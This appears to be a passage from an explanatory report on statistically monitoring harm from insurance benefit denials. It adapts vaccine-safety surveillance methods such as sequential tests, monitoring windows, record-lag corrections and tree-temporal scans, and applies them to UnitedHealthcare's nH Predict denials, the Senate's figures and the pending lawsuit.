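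An insurer's overall denial rate can change even when its decisions do not. Some insurers exempt doctors whose requests they almost always approve. If an insurer denies 100 of 1,000 requests, then exempts the doctors who filed 400 of the approved ones, its denial rate rises from 10% to 17%. An insurer can also lower its rate by requiring authorization for routine care that it always approves. KFF had earlier found that insurers with more requests per enrollee denied a smaller share of them, so denials per enrollee were similar across insurers. Denials per 1,000 enrollees would therefore be a better measure, but the rule does not require insurers to publish any counts.

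Without counts, a reader can't tell whether "0% approved after appeal" means that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. The median decision time can also hide long waits. An insurer could accurately report a median of one day while a tenth of its patients waited two weeks.

Different methods also make the figures hard to reconcile. KFF's *Insurers’ Prior Authorization Data Offers Little Insight* reports that UnitedHealthcare's website gave an approval rate of 95% in Medicare Advantage, which seems incompatible with the 17% denial rate in KFF's later analysis. That analysis covered standard requests separately and weighted each contract by its enrollment, and CMS had not specified which requests insurers should count. The two figures may therefore describe different things, and a member of the public comparing insurers could not tell whether they do.

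CMS has proposed requiring counts and standard definitions, which would solve some of these problems, but insurers would still not have to publish figures by type of service. The CMS pilot mentioned earlier should supply those, but KFF says the data will not be available for several years. Massachusetts has moved faster, ordering private insurers in 2025 to submit counts for each category of service and publishing the results in 2026. The state then banned prior authorization for a range of services, including some, such as physical therapy, that insurers had almost always approved.

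## How long should monitoring run, and how often should it look?

Even a well-chosen measure gives a late warning or none if the auditor counts events over the wrong period. Five lengths of time are easy to confuse. The table applies them to Ruth Alder, whose coverage ended on March 15. She fell on April 6 and died on July 10.

| Length of time | What it covers | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to harm | From the decision to the injury | 22 days to her fall, 117 days to her death |
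| Monitoring window | The period after a decision in which an event counts | Perhaps 30 days for readmissions and 90 for deaths |
| Record lag | From the event to a nearly complete file | One to three months |
| Interval between looks | From one test to the next | A month, if the auditor tests monthly |
| Surveillance period | From the first test to the last | Perhaps two years |

An auditor who counts only deaths within 90 days will miss Ruth's, however often they test and however long they continue. Frequent testing also can't make up for outcomes or records that are slow to arrive.

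Some harms also take a long time to recognize. *Incidence rates of narcolepsy diagnoses in Taiwan, Canada, and Europe* includes a simulation of a vaccine that raises the risk of narcolepsy, a sleep disorder. In the conditions tried, the analysis found the increased risk only when the simulation shortened the time between first symptoms and diagnosis. A wrongful benefit debt can stay hidden in the same way if the recipient hears about it years later.

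### Choosing the window

Monitoring of a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox shows how the choice of window can affect the results. In 2007 the Vaccine Safety Datalink began weekly checks on small children who had received the vaccine, counting seizures for 42 days after each dose. A signal appeared after about 43,000 doses. *Measles-Mumps-Rubella-Varicella Combination Vaccine and the Risk of Febrile Seizures* reports the follow-up, which compared 83,107 children given the combined vaccine with 376,354 given the chickenpox vaccine and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine as separate injections on the same day.

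The extra seizures came almost entirely on days 7 to 10, when the combined vaccine doubled the risk compared with the separate vaccines. The study found no significant increase in any of the five other periods it examined. The table below is calculated from the study's unadjusted rates and assumes that both groups had the same risk on all other days, equal to a quarter of the separate vaccines' peak.

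| Window | Seizures per 10,000 children, separate vaccines | Seizures per 10,000 children, combined vaccine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days 0 to 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Days 7 to 10 | 4.6 | 9.3 | 2.0 |
| Days 0 to 42 | 15.9 | 20.5 | 1.3 |

A one-week window would have missed all the extra seizures. The six-week window includes them all, but also about 11 seizures per 10,000 that would have happened anyway, which makes a doubling look like a 30% increase.

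Studies of other vaccines show the same dilution. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) cites a Mexican study of a bowel obstruction that sometimes follows rotavirus vaccination. The risk was six times the normal level in the first week after the first dose, but only twice normal over the first month. In *SARS-CoV-2 Vaccination and Myocarditis in a Nordic Cohort Study*, 135 of the 213 cases of heart inflammation within 28 days of a second dose came in the first week.

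Shorter windows are not always better. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* tested a method of screening many drugs for side effects. Cutting the window from 30 days to 15 helped the method find more of the real side effects in one database, but it also raised more false alarms. Some harms, such as tendon ruptures after the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, were more frequent in the second half of the 30-day window.

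Vaccine researchers can often use a later period as the comparison. *Surveillance for Adverse Events After COVID-19 mRNA Vaccination* (2021) compared people in the first 21 days after a dose with similar people 22 to 42 days after theirs. This works if the danger is over by day 22. But a patient who loses two weeks of rehabilitation may be weaker for months, so the later weeks would include some of the harm and make the early weeks look normal. For denials, the comparison should come from before the system's launch or from other patients.

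Experts studying the same harm can choose different windows. According to *The use of observed-to-expected analyses as a signal detection tool*, vaccine makers and regulators used different windows for COVID-19 vaccines even after the makers had met to agree on common ones. One response was to repeat the analysis with windows of 7, 14, 21 and 42 days. An insurer's auditor could do the same if she chooses the windows before seeing the results and corrects for the extra tests.

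### Records that are still arriving

Recent months nearly always look better than they were because some harms have not yet been recorded. In a hypothetical example, an insurer's patients normally have 200 readmissions a month, and the number rises to 240 in May. An auditor who checks the records on June 30 may miss some or all of that increase.

| Month | Actual readmissions | Share on file by June 30 | Readmissions on file | Normal number × share on file |
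|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 200 | 99% | 198 | 198 |
| April | 200 | 95% | 190 | 190 |
| May | 240 | 85% | 204 | 170 |
| June | 240 | 40% | 96 | 80 |

A manager who reads only the readmissions on file would see a slight rise in May and then a large improvement. The last column corrects for the lag by reducing the normal number to what should be on file by now. By that measure, May and June are both 20% too high. Together they have 300 readmissions on file instead of the normal 250, an excess of about three times the usual chance variation.

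*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* uses this correction. Korean insurance claims can take three months to become available, and sometimes more than six. The researchers used earlier claims to estimate what share of diagnoses had normally arrived after one month, two months and so on, and multiplied the expected number of illnesses by that share. They treated the data as complete once 95% of claims were in.

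The correction fails if the lag changes. If hospitals started filing faster and 48% of June's readmissions were on file by June 30, a normal month would also show 96, and the auditor would suspect a harm that did not exist. Slower filing would hide a real harm. New denial software could slow filing by rejecting more bills, which hospitals would then have to resubmit. The auditor should recalculate the shares regularly and check any early alarm once the records are complete.

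The alternative is to wait until most of the data have arrived. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies that monitored vaccines in near real time. Researchers commonly wait for at least 90% of the data, which in the Vaccine Safety Datalink has meant 12 weeks. During the pandemic, when 12 weeks seemed too long, some researchers corrected for the lag instead.

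More than half of the 18 studies tested weekly and about a quarter monthly. Testing more often requires a stricter threshold for each test. The Datalink's COVID-19 study planned weekly tests for two years, so any single test needed a result below 0.48% to keep the overall false-alarm rate under 5%. Once the evidence is sufficient, the average wait for the next test is half the interval between tests, so testing weekly instead of monthly shortens the wait by about 11 days. That helps with a denial rate, which the insurer knows within days, but hardly matters for deaths that take three months to appear in the records.

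### How many decisions an alarm takes

A short calculation gives the time needed to collect enough evidence. Suppose harm normally follows a share p of decisions, and the auditor suspects that the share has risen to q. In Wald's test, each harmful decision adds ln(q/p) to her running sum. Each harmless one adds ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is slightly negative. If the rate really is q, the average gain per decision is

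D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily data can distinguish the new rate from the old one. For a false-alarm rate of α, the sum has to reach ln(1/α), which is 3.0 when α is 5%. The average number of decisions before an alarm is therefore about

ln(1/α)/D

*On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) proves that no valid test can do better on average when cases are independent and all carry the same risk. Wald's test does slightly worse than the formula because the last harmful decision usually carries the sum past the threshold. This adds at most 14% for an increase of half and 23% for a doubling.

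The table applies the formula with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

| Old rate | New rate | Decisions needed | Months at 100 decisions a month | Months at 1,000 | Months at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 2,740 | 27 | 2.7 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 2% | 770 | 7.7 | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 7.5% | 520 | 5.2 | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 10% | 145 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.01 |

Detecting a 50% increase takes about 3.6 times as many decisions as detecting a doubling, and smaller increases take many more. In the earlier example, detecting a rise in readmissions from 20% to 22% takes about 2,450 patients, so a nursing facility with 50 such patients a year would need 49 years.

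The table gives averages, and the actual wait varies a lot by chance. For a doubling from 1%, roughly one alarm in ten would take more than twice as long as the average. The auditor also has to guess the size of the increase correctly. If she designs the test for a doubling from 5% and the rate rises only to 7.5%, she needs about 1,520 decisions instead of 520. MaxSPRT doesn't require this guess, but it uses a higher threshold. For very small increases of unknown size, Agrawal and colleagues show that even the best test needs somewhat more data than the formula predicts.

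The months in the table do not include the monitoring window or the record lag. An insurer that makes 10,000 decisions a month would have enough patients within days and then wait months to learn what happened to them. For a small agency, the main obstacle is usually that it makes too few decisions.

The formula also shows how many more doses a test needs when its window is badly chosen. With the seizure rates above, a test that counted only days 7 to 10 would need about 17,000 doses on average, while one that counted all six weeks would need about 48,000.

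### What splitting the data costs and gains

An auditor can test all decisions together or test each service, region or group of patients separately. Suppose an insurer makes 1,000 decisions a month, 100 in each of ten services, and harm normally follows 5% of them. A separate test for each service would have only 100 decisions a month. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, the auditor would also have to limit the chance in each test to 0.5%, which raises the threshold for an alarm from 3.0 to 5.3.

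| | One combined test | Ten separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| Harm doubles in all ten services | 0.15 months | 2.6 months |
| Harm doubles in one service | 12 months | 2.6 months |

Splitting the monitoring by service is worse than combining it if the harm affects every service, though the first of the ten alarms would usually come sooner than the 2.6-month average for any one service. If only one service is affected, the overall rate rises only from 5% to 5.5%. The 12-month figure also depends on using a test designed for an increase that small. A combined test designed for a doubling would probably never raise an alarm, because its sum would fall on average.

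The auditor can run the combined test alongside the separate ones, since sharing the 5% among 11 tests instead of ten raises the threshold only from 5.3 to 5.4. But even separate tests are slow when a group is small and the outcome is rare. With 100 decisions a month, one of ten separate tests would take four years to detect a rise from 1% to 1.5%.

The Korean researchers split their data by age, dose and type of vaccine. For heart inflammation after a first dose of an mRNA vaccine, the signal among people aged 18 to 39 came in September 2021, after 11 cases, at nearly seven times the expected rate. Among those aged 40 to 64, where the rate was only about twice what was expected, the signal came in December, after 47 cases. South Korea's disease control agency recognized the link in March 2022. Reports from abroad may have made Korean doctors more alert to the condition, so the signals might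 have been weaker without those reports. The researchers did not correct for the number of groups, which they warn makes false alarms more likely.

### When nobody knows what to look for

All these tests require the auditor to name the harm and the time window. Patients who lose rehabilitation might fall or develop pressure sores, infections or depression, each after a different delay. A tree-based scan statistic searches many outcomes at once, and its "tree-temporal" version also searches many time windows.

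The tree is a hierarchy of diagnoses. One branch might be injuries, which divides into fractures, which divide into hip fractures. A harm spread thinly over several kinds of fracture may be visible only on the larger branch. Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024), in *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, describe a version that compares patients with themselves at other times. For every branch and every window, the computer calculates

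a ln[(a/(a + b)) / (r/(r + c))] + b ln[(b/(a + b)) / (c/(r + c))]

where a is the number of events inside the window, b the number outside it, r the length of the window and c the length of the remaining time. The result counts only if there are more events inside the window than its length would predict.

Suppose 60 patients fall during the 84 days after their coverage ends, 20 of them on days 15 to 28. That window is a sixth of the time, so we would expect ten falls if they were spread evenly, and the formula gives 4.9. This would be strong evidence if we had planned to test only that window. But *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* searched windows of two to 42 days starting on any of the first 28 days after vaccination, which allows about 770 windows for each diagnosis. If we searched that many windows for each of 500 diagnoses, some would look alarming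 by chance.

The computer therefore estimates how high the maximum tends to be by chance alone. It gives every event a random date, repeats the entire search, and records the highest value. After 999 repetitions, the real maximum counts as a signal only if it is among the top 50 of all 1,000 maximums. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%, however many branches and windows the search covers. The seizure researchers found the dangerous days the same way, although they searched only windows and already knew the outcome.

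Comparing patients with themselves has two weaknesses for denials. It can't detect a harm that raises the risk equally on all 84 days. It also assumes that events would otherwise be spread evenly, but people are most likely to return to a hospital soon after leaving it. Haguinet and colleagues tested two other versions that compare groups. In data from two trials of a shingles vaccine, the self-comparison found 80 known side effects, the most of any version, but only 60% of its signals were correct. One group comparison found 38, and 90% of its signals were correct. In simulations, the other group comparison was best at finding lasting effects, so it may suit denials better.

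*Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found 44 studies of tree-based scans, mostly about drugs and vaccines. New York City's health department has used related scans since 2014 to look for clusters of infectious disease, according to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*. An agency could build a similar tree from complaint types or reasons for readmission. Any signal would need confirmation in new data, because the search picks the most extreme result.

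### A schedule for a denial system

The following schedule is an inference from vaccine monitoring and the calculations above. No regulator prescribes it, and nobody has tested it on benefit denials. It assumes an insurer that handles 1,000 requests for nursing-facility care a month and denies 12%.

| When | What to measure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Every measure below, for at least a year and preferably two | Nobody can collect this baseline afterward |
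| Weekly | Denial rate by service, agreement with the software, decision times | Available within days and based on many decisions |
| Monthly | Appeals, overturned denials, and a random sample of denials nobody appealed | Too few cases for weekly tests |
| Quarterly | Readmissions within 7 and 30 days | Patients need time to return and records need time to arrive |
| Yearly | Deaths within 90 and 180 days | Any effect is probably small, and the comparison needs care |
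| After each change of model, rule or vendor | All of these, with new running sums | Earlier results may no longer apply |

The baseline should cover at least one year because rates vary by season and from year to year. In the Korean study, the normal rate of heart inflammation among people aged 18 to 39 was 42% higher in 2019 than in 2018. The researchers used the lower rate to avoid missing a harm, which made false alarms more likely. When they adjusted for season, two signals for severe allergic reactions disappeared.

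If the denial rate jumped from 12% to 18%, a weekly test would need about 200 requests to detect the change, less than a week's worth. A rise to 14% would take seven or eight weeks to detect. A CUSUM chart suits these measures because the insurer will track them indefinitely.

Appeals are scarcer. At the usual rate of 18%, patients would appeal about 22 of the month's 120 denials, and a 50% increase would take just over a month to detect. The random sample would show whether the denials nobody appealed were getting worse.

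Detecting a rise in readmissions from 20% to 22% would take about two and a half months' worth of patients if the insurer followed 1,000 a month. The seven-day count gives an earlier indication, but the 30-day count would include Ruth's return to the hospital on day 22. Her death would appear only in the 180-day count.

An increase in deaths is the hardest harm to detect. In the earlier example, denials raised the death rate among everyone who made a request from 10% to 10.36%. Even if the insurer knew the baseline rate exactly, it would need about 42,000 requests, or three and a half years of data, to detect that increase. The 19 insurers in the inspector general's report received more than twice that many requests in June 2024 alone, so Medicare could collect enough by combining their data. Bias would then be a bigger problem than chance, since a relative increase of 3.6% is well within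 the errors that Schuemie and colleagues found in historical comparisons. Reviewing deaths yearly leaves time to build a matched comparison group.

The auditor should restart the running sums when the model, rule or vendor changes, so that a good record under the old version doesn't offset harm under the new one. The auditor should still keep the baseline from before launch, or a series of small increases in harm could go unnoticed.

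Each restart of the test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the later tests need stricter limits. If a vendor updates its software every month, restarting each time would also reset the evidence before it could accumulate. The auditor should therefore run a second test that continues across all versions.

Monitoring should last as long as the system is in use, because a denial system can become harmful in its fifth year. Most of the vaccine studies that Gandhi and colleagues reviewed covered two years or less, which is reasonable for a vaccine whose side effects appear within weeks but would miss harm that emerges this late. A change in the law should prompt a review even if the software has not changed. In Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, an outdated program caused the unlawful cancellations.

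## How early could the nH Predict denials have been flagged?

Past denial rates from UnitedHealthcare, the insurance business of UnitedHealth Group, are detailed enough to try out parts of such a schedule. In October 2024 Senate investigators published four years of these rates for each type of facility that treats patients after a hospital stay. During those years UnitedHealthcare handed management of this post-acute care to naviHealth, whose software for predicting length of stay, nH Predict, is now the subject of a lawsuit.

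### What nH Predict estimates

According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026), nH Predict compares a patient with a database of about six million others. In a court filing, *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group says that for someone in a nursing facility, the software estimates how long they will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and their risk of returning to the hospital.

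About 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, use these estimates when they review ongoing stays. They can approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator doubts that a patient still qualifies, one of about 122 physician medical directors decides. UnitedHealth Group says that these physicians apply Medicare's rules to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that naviHealth does not use the software for rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals.

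Even on this account, the software influences decisions. Coordinators use it to help schedule their reviews of whether a stay should continue. A patient first reviewed on day 14 can lose coverage a week earlier than a similar patient first reviewed on day 21.

Critics describe a much stronger influence. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*, recounts a 2023 report by the health news site STAT that managers wanted rehabilitation stays to end within 1% of the number of days the software projected. Potter adds that employees who missed the target risked discipline. For a 14-day prediction, 1% is less than four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average over many patients. Coordinators could then allow a long stay only if shorter ones offset it.

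### From the first contract to the lawsuit

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | naviHealth starts managing some post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare and using nH Predict for its members |
| May 2020 | A UnitedHealth Group subsidiary buys naviHealth |
| 2021 | UnitedHealthcare moves post-acute care for its Medicare Advantage members to naviHealth |
| 2022 | naviHealth's first full year in charge of this care |
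| March 2023 | STAT publishes its first investigation |
| May 2023 | A Senate subcommittee opens an inquiry |
| November 2023 | Patients' families sue |
| October 2024 | The subcommittee's majority staff publish their report |
| February 2025 | A judge dismisses most of the claims but lets two contract claims proceed |
| September 2025 | The court refuses to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to the named plaintiffs |
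| March 2026 | The court orders UnitedHealth Group to hand over records going back to January 2017 |
| September 2026 | UnitedHealth Group files its latest answer, denying the allegations |

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, and Lokken's family then paid for his care for nearly a year until he died. UnitedHealth Group admits in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) that it received appeals on his behalf and did not cover his care after its denial. The appeals evidently failed, so his case would count as a correct denial in an overturn rate.

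The court is unlikely to settle whether patients like Lokken needed more care, because federal Medicare law blocks most of the claims. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealthcare kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for their insurance. They could win damages on that theory without proving that anyone's health suffered.

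A verdict is also far off. The magistrate judge's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) set a trial-ready date of about December 6, 2027, more than eight years after naviHealth began using the software for UnitedHealthcare members. In September the court postponed one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to others.

### The Senate's figures

*Refusal of Recovery* (U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2024) gives the number of requests for admission that UnitedHealthcare received and the share it initially denied.

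| Year | Nursing facilities | Rehabilitation facilities | Long-term care hospitals | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% of 215,469 | 43.6% of 34,476 | 53.7% of 7,802 | 8.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% of 198,453 | 41.8% of 34,546 | 50.9% of 7,194 | 10.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% of 252,873 | 55.4% of 45,682 | 69.2% of 9,189 | 16.3% |
| 2022 | 12.6% of 272,687 | 71.4% of 46,395 | 83.7% of 8,393 | 22.7% |

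For nursing facilities, denials rose from about 3,000 in 2019 to 34,000 in 2022, while requests rose by only 27%. Over the same period, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for all types of care went from 7.3% to 7.6%.

### How soon a test would have given an alarm

Wald's test can show how quickly an analyst with the nursing-facility figures could have noticed the change. She takes the 2019 rate of 1.4% as her baseline, designs the test to detect a doubling to 2.8%, and accepts a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. That rate is low so that a regulator could monitor many insurers at once. With 19 insurers and three types of facility, the chance of even one false alarm would still be under 6%.

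Each denial adds ln 2, or 0.693, to her running sum, and each approval subtracts 0.0143. The alarm comes when the sum reaches ln 1,000, or 6.91. At the 2022 denial rate of 12.6%, the average gain per request is

0.126 × 0.693 − 0.874 × 0.0143 = 0.075

The alarm would therefore come after about 6.91/0.075 = 92 requests. About 12 of these would be denials, compared with one at the old rate. UnitedHealthcare received about 750 such requests a day in 2022, so the test would have needed a few hours of data.

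The rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6% over several years, so the earlier years matter more. The table shows the results of the same test for each year's average rate.

| Year | Denial rate | Requests per day | Requests needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.1% | 542 | 470 |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 693 | 185 |
| 2022 | 12.6% | 747 | 92 |

Even the 2020 increase would have taken less than a day to detect once the rate reached its average for that year. Yearly figures don't show when the rate reached that level, but if it did so at any point in 2020, the alarm would have come more than two years before STAT's first investigation.

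An analyst with only the overall denial rate would have learned much less. Even a test designed for exactly the increase from 7.3% to 7.6% needs about 105,000 requests. Medicare Advantage insurers received more than 46 million requests in 2022, so an insurer with a tenth of them would have reached 105,000 in just over a week. But the alarm would have shown only an increase of 0.3 percentage points, which looks trivial, and would not have shown that nursing facilities were involved.

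Combining the three types of facility would probably also have delayed detection. In 2020 the denial rate for nursing facilities tripled, but the rates for the other two fell slightly, so the combined rate rose only from 8.7% to 10.9%. A test designed to detect a doubling of the combined rate would probably have missed this increase, because its running sum would have fallen on average. It would have caught the problem only as the rate rose further in 2021.

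The main obstacle was therefore access to data for each type of facility, not statistical power. UnitedHealthcare could have run the test at any time, but CMS could not because it collected only totals for all services. CMS had declined to require insurers to report by service because it thought that much detail could be overwhelming.

If the annual reports had included one line for nursing facilities, CMS could have seen the tripling in early 2021, about three and a half years before the Senate report. In 2021 and 2022 UnitedHealthcare issued about 45,000 more nursing-facility denials than it would have at its 2019 rate. The figures do not seem to have been hard to compile, since one of the company's exhibits is dated two months after the inquiry opened.

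### Was 2019 a fair baseline?

The pandemic complicates the comparison with 2019. From March 2020 to May 2023, Medicare relaxed some admission rules so that hospitals could free up beds, and some insurers temporarily suspended prior authorization in parts of the country. Both changes should have lowered denial rates, although they may also have changed which patients requested admission. The Senate's figures for two other large insurers help separate the effects of the pandemic from those of UnitedHealthcare's own decisions.

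| Nursing-facility denial rate | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

Humana's rate fell in 2020 and CVS's barely changed, so the pandemic alone is unlikely to explain why UnitedHealthcare's tripled. If the relaxed rules held down UnitedHealthcare's rate too, it would have risen even more without them.

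The baseline is also flawed because naviHealth started working for UnitedHealthcare halfway through 2019. If naviHealth raised denials immediately, the rate before it started was below 1.4%, and a test using that lower rate as its baseline would have flagged the increase even sooner.

A more serious objection is that UnitedHealthcare's earlier denial rate of 1.4% may have been too low, since CVS was denying almost one in five requests. By 2022 UnitedHealthcare's rate was between those of Humana and CVS, so a regulator comparing the three insurers that year would have seen nothing unusual. The increase could have been partly a correction of lax reviews. A test for a change in the rate cannot distinguish such a correction from wrongful denials, so the next step would have been to review a random sample of the files.

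### Was the algorithm responsible?

It isn't clear that nH Predict caused the increase. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the software did not make decisions about admissions. A naviHealth presentation from January 2022 describes a coordinator using it while a patient is still in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement, but the company says the document is wrong if it suggests that the algorithm decided. UnitedHealth Group says coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of these reviews since May 2023, which doesn't explain how they used it before then.

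Denial rates at rehabilitation facilities and long-term care hospitals provide a rough check on nH Predict's role, similar to the negative controls in vaccine research. They rose by 28 and 30 percentage points respectively, and the software cannot explain those increases if naviHealth did not use it for these facilities. The increases began in 2021, the year UnitedHealthcare moved post-acute care to naviHealth. This suggests that how naviHealth managed cases, or what UnitedHealthcare asked of it, mattered more than the algorithm.

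Humana's figures are consistent with the same conclusion. Humana has contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its nursing-facility denial rate was lower in 2022 than in 2019. This is weak evidence because the Senate's figures don't separate requests that naviHealth handled from the rest. Monthly rates would be more informative because they would show whether denials jumped when naviHealth took over.

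Other software may have contributed. In early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed human review. According to the minutes of an April 2021 committee meeting, reviewers worked faster and denied more requests. The committee heard that this was because the reviewers were finding evidence that the original review had missed, and it tentatively approved the model a month later. The committee could have tested this explanation by asking independent clinicians to review the additional denials without knowing which ones they were.

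### More denials, but how much harm?

The figures also do not show how many patients the denials harmed. Some people probably recovered just as well at home. The subcommittee cites studies in which Medicare Advantage members used less post-acute care than people in original Medicare but did as well or better. Most of these studies use data from 2018 or earlier, before UnitedHealthcare's denials increased.

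Home care is much cheaper than a stay in a nursing facility, so an insurer has a financial reason to prefer it even when it is not enough. In original Medicare in 2022, a nursing facility stay cost an average of about $14,650, compared with $1,907 for 30 days of home health visits. UnitedHealthcare processed more than four times as many requests for home health care in 2022 as in 2021. The company attributes the growth to factors including new authorization requirements and patients' preferences. The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not tell how many of these patients had first been refused a nursing facility. Linking the home health requests to the nursing facility requests would show how many, and adding hospital records would show how often the refused patients were readmitted.

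The inspector general found that about 13% of prior authorization denials in 2019 met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share of UnitedHealthcare's 45,000 additional denials were wrong, about 6,000 of those requests would have met the rules. This estimate is very rough because the inspector general's figure covers all services and 15 insurers. The true number could be far higher or lower.

### What fast-track appeals could have shown

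The lawsuit mainly concerns people like Ruth Alder, whose coverage ended after they had entered a facility. The Senate's figures don't include these decisions. If UnitedHealthcare approved someone's stay in a nursing facility and ended coverage two weeks later, the request still counts as an approval.

Fast-track appeals, like the one Ruth could have made when she received her notice, would have provided the best outside evidence about stays cut short. Each outside reviewer knows which insurer made the decision, but at least two companies, Livanta and Acentra, review these appeals, so someone would have had to combine their records.

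The number of appeals per 1,000 termination notices and the share of appeals that patients won would have been more useful warning signs than the number of notices. Facilities must give a notice to every patient whose covered care is ending, including those who have recovered, so the number of notices mostly follows the number of stays and would not have helped much on its own. Another warning sign would have been patients who won an appeal and then received a new notice a few days later.

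No count of fast-track appeals against UnitedHealthcare appears to be public, but a hypothetical example shows how quickly they could have given a warning. UnitedHealthcare approved about 190,000 nursing-facility requests in 2020, or nearly 16,000 a month. If 1% of these patients had filed a fast-track appeal, reviewers would have received about 160 appeals a month. Again with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, detecting a rise from 30% to 45% in the share of appeals that patients won would take about 140 appeals, which would have arrived in less than a month. If only 0.2% of patients had appealed, detection would have taken a little over four months.

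So if naviHealth's arrival in July 2019 had caused such an increase, outside reviewers with a baseline from before July could have noticed it before the end of that year. They would still have known nothing about patients who did not appeal.

To learn whether the software was responsible, someone would also have to compare the date coverage ended with the predicted date, but a match alone wouldn't be enough. The Senate report describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019 and for whom nH Predict projected a stay of 16.6 days. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. The coordinator may have followed the prediction, or the prediction may simply have been accurate. The patient probably had an insurer other than UnitedHealthcare, whose members weren't yet subject to the software when the stay began.

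Software updates could help to separate these explanations. An update that predicts shorter stays for patients with hip fractures does not change their medical needs. If their covered stays shorten in the month of the update, while those of similar patients at insurers without the software do not, employees are probably following the prediction.

The lawsuit may produce some of this evidence. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth Group to produce documents about nH Predict's design and use, and about how the company evaluated and paid the employees involved (*Order*, 2026). The order included records from before July 2019, because a change in the company's practices could be circumstantial evidence for the plaintiffs. It did not include the software's data, rules or source code. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against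 UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the documents will not be publicly available, so regulators and researchers may learn only what the parties cite in open court.

### The 90% error rate

The plaintiffs claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that this is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that the plaintiffs also say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) cites separate figures from the lawsuit, over 90% for claim denials and over 80% for prior authorization denials. UnitedHealth Group denies the allegations. It says one allegation, about claim denials, appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market.

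If the plaintiffs' percentages apply to denials, patients would appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody would review the other 99,800. The share of wrongful denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of the unreviewed denials were wrongful, to 99.98%, if all of them were. The 90% success rate on appeal is therefore almost no evidence about the denials that patients did not appeal.

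The 0.2% may instead be a share of all patients, including those whose care the insurer never denied. If one patient in ten received a denial, 0.2% of all patients would be 2% of those denied. The range would then be 1.8% to 99.8%, which is hardly more informative.

It is also a stretch to call the figure the algorithm's error rate, because a reversal is a judgment about the insurer's final decision, which involved a coordinator and a physician as well as the software. A reversal does not show how many days the prediction was off. To measure that, independent clinicians who hadn't seen the software's predictions would have to estimate how long a random sample of patients needed to stay.

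A 90% reversal rate is still a good reason to investigate, and the investigation can be small. Reviewing a random sample of 100 unappealed terminations would have been enough to estimate the share that were wrongful to within about ten percentage points.

### Predicting who will appeal

UnitedHealthcare employees noticed the frequent appeals and reversals at least two months before STAT's investigation. In December 2022 a working group met to discuss how machine learning could help with post-acute care decisions. A summary of its next meeting, on January 9, 2023, refers to "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates."

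The group said it aimed to make the right decision early and avoid an appeal, partly by collecting better information with the original request, which would help patients. But it also asked whether machine learning could identify cases likely to be appealed, and what reviewers could do to change the outcome. The subcommittee suspected that the company might correct only the denials it expected patients to challenge. The emails describe the use of machine learning as a question for later, not as a finished system.

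Such a system could make appeals useless as a warning. For example, an insurer might issue 1,000 denials, of which 300 are wrong. If 100 patients appeal and 90 win, the insurer could then learn to predict exactly who will appeal successfully and approve those 90 requests at the start.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 910 |
| Wrongful denials | 300 | 210 |
| Appeals | 100 | 10 |
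| Successful appeals | 90 | 0 |
| Overturn rate | 90% | 0% |

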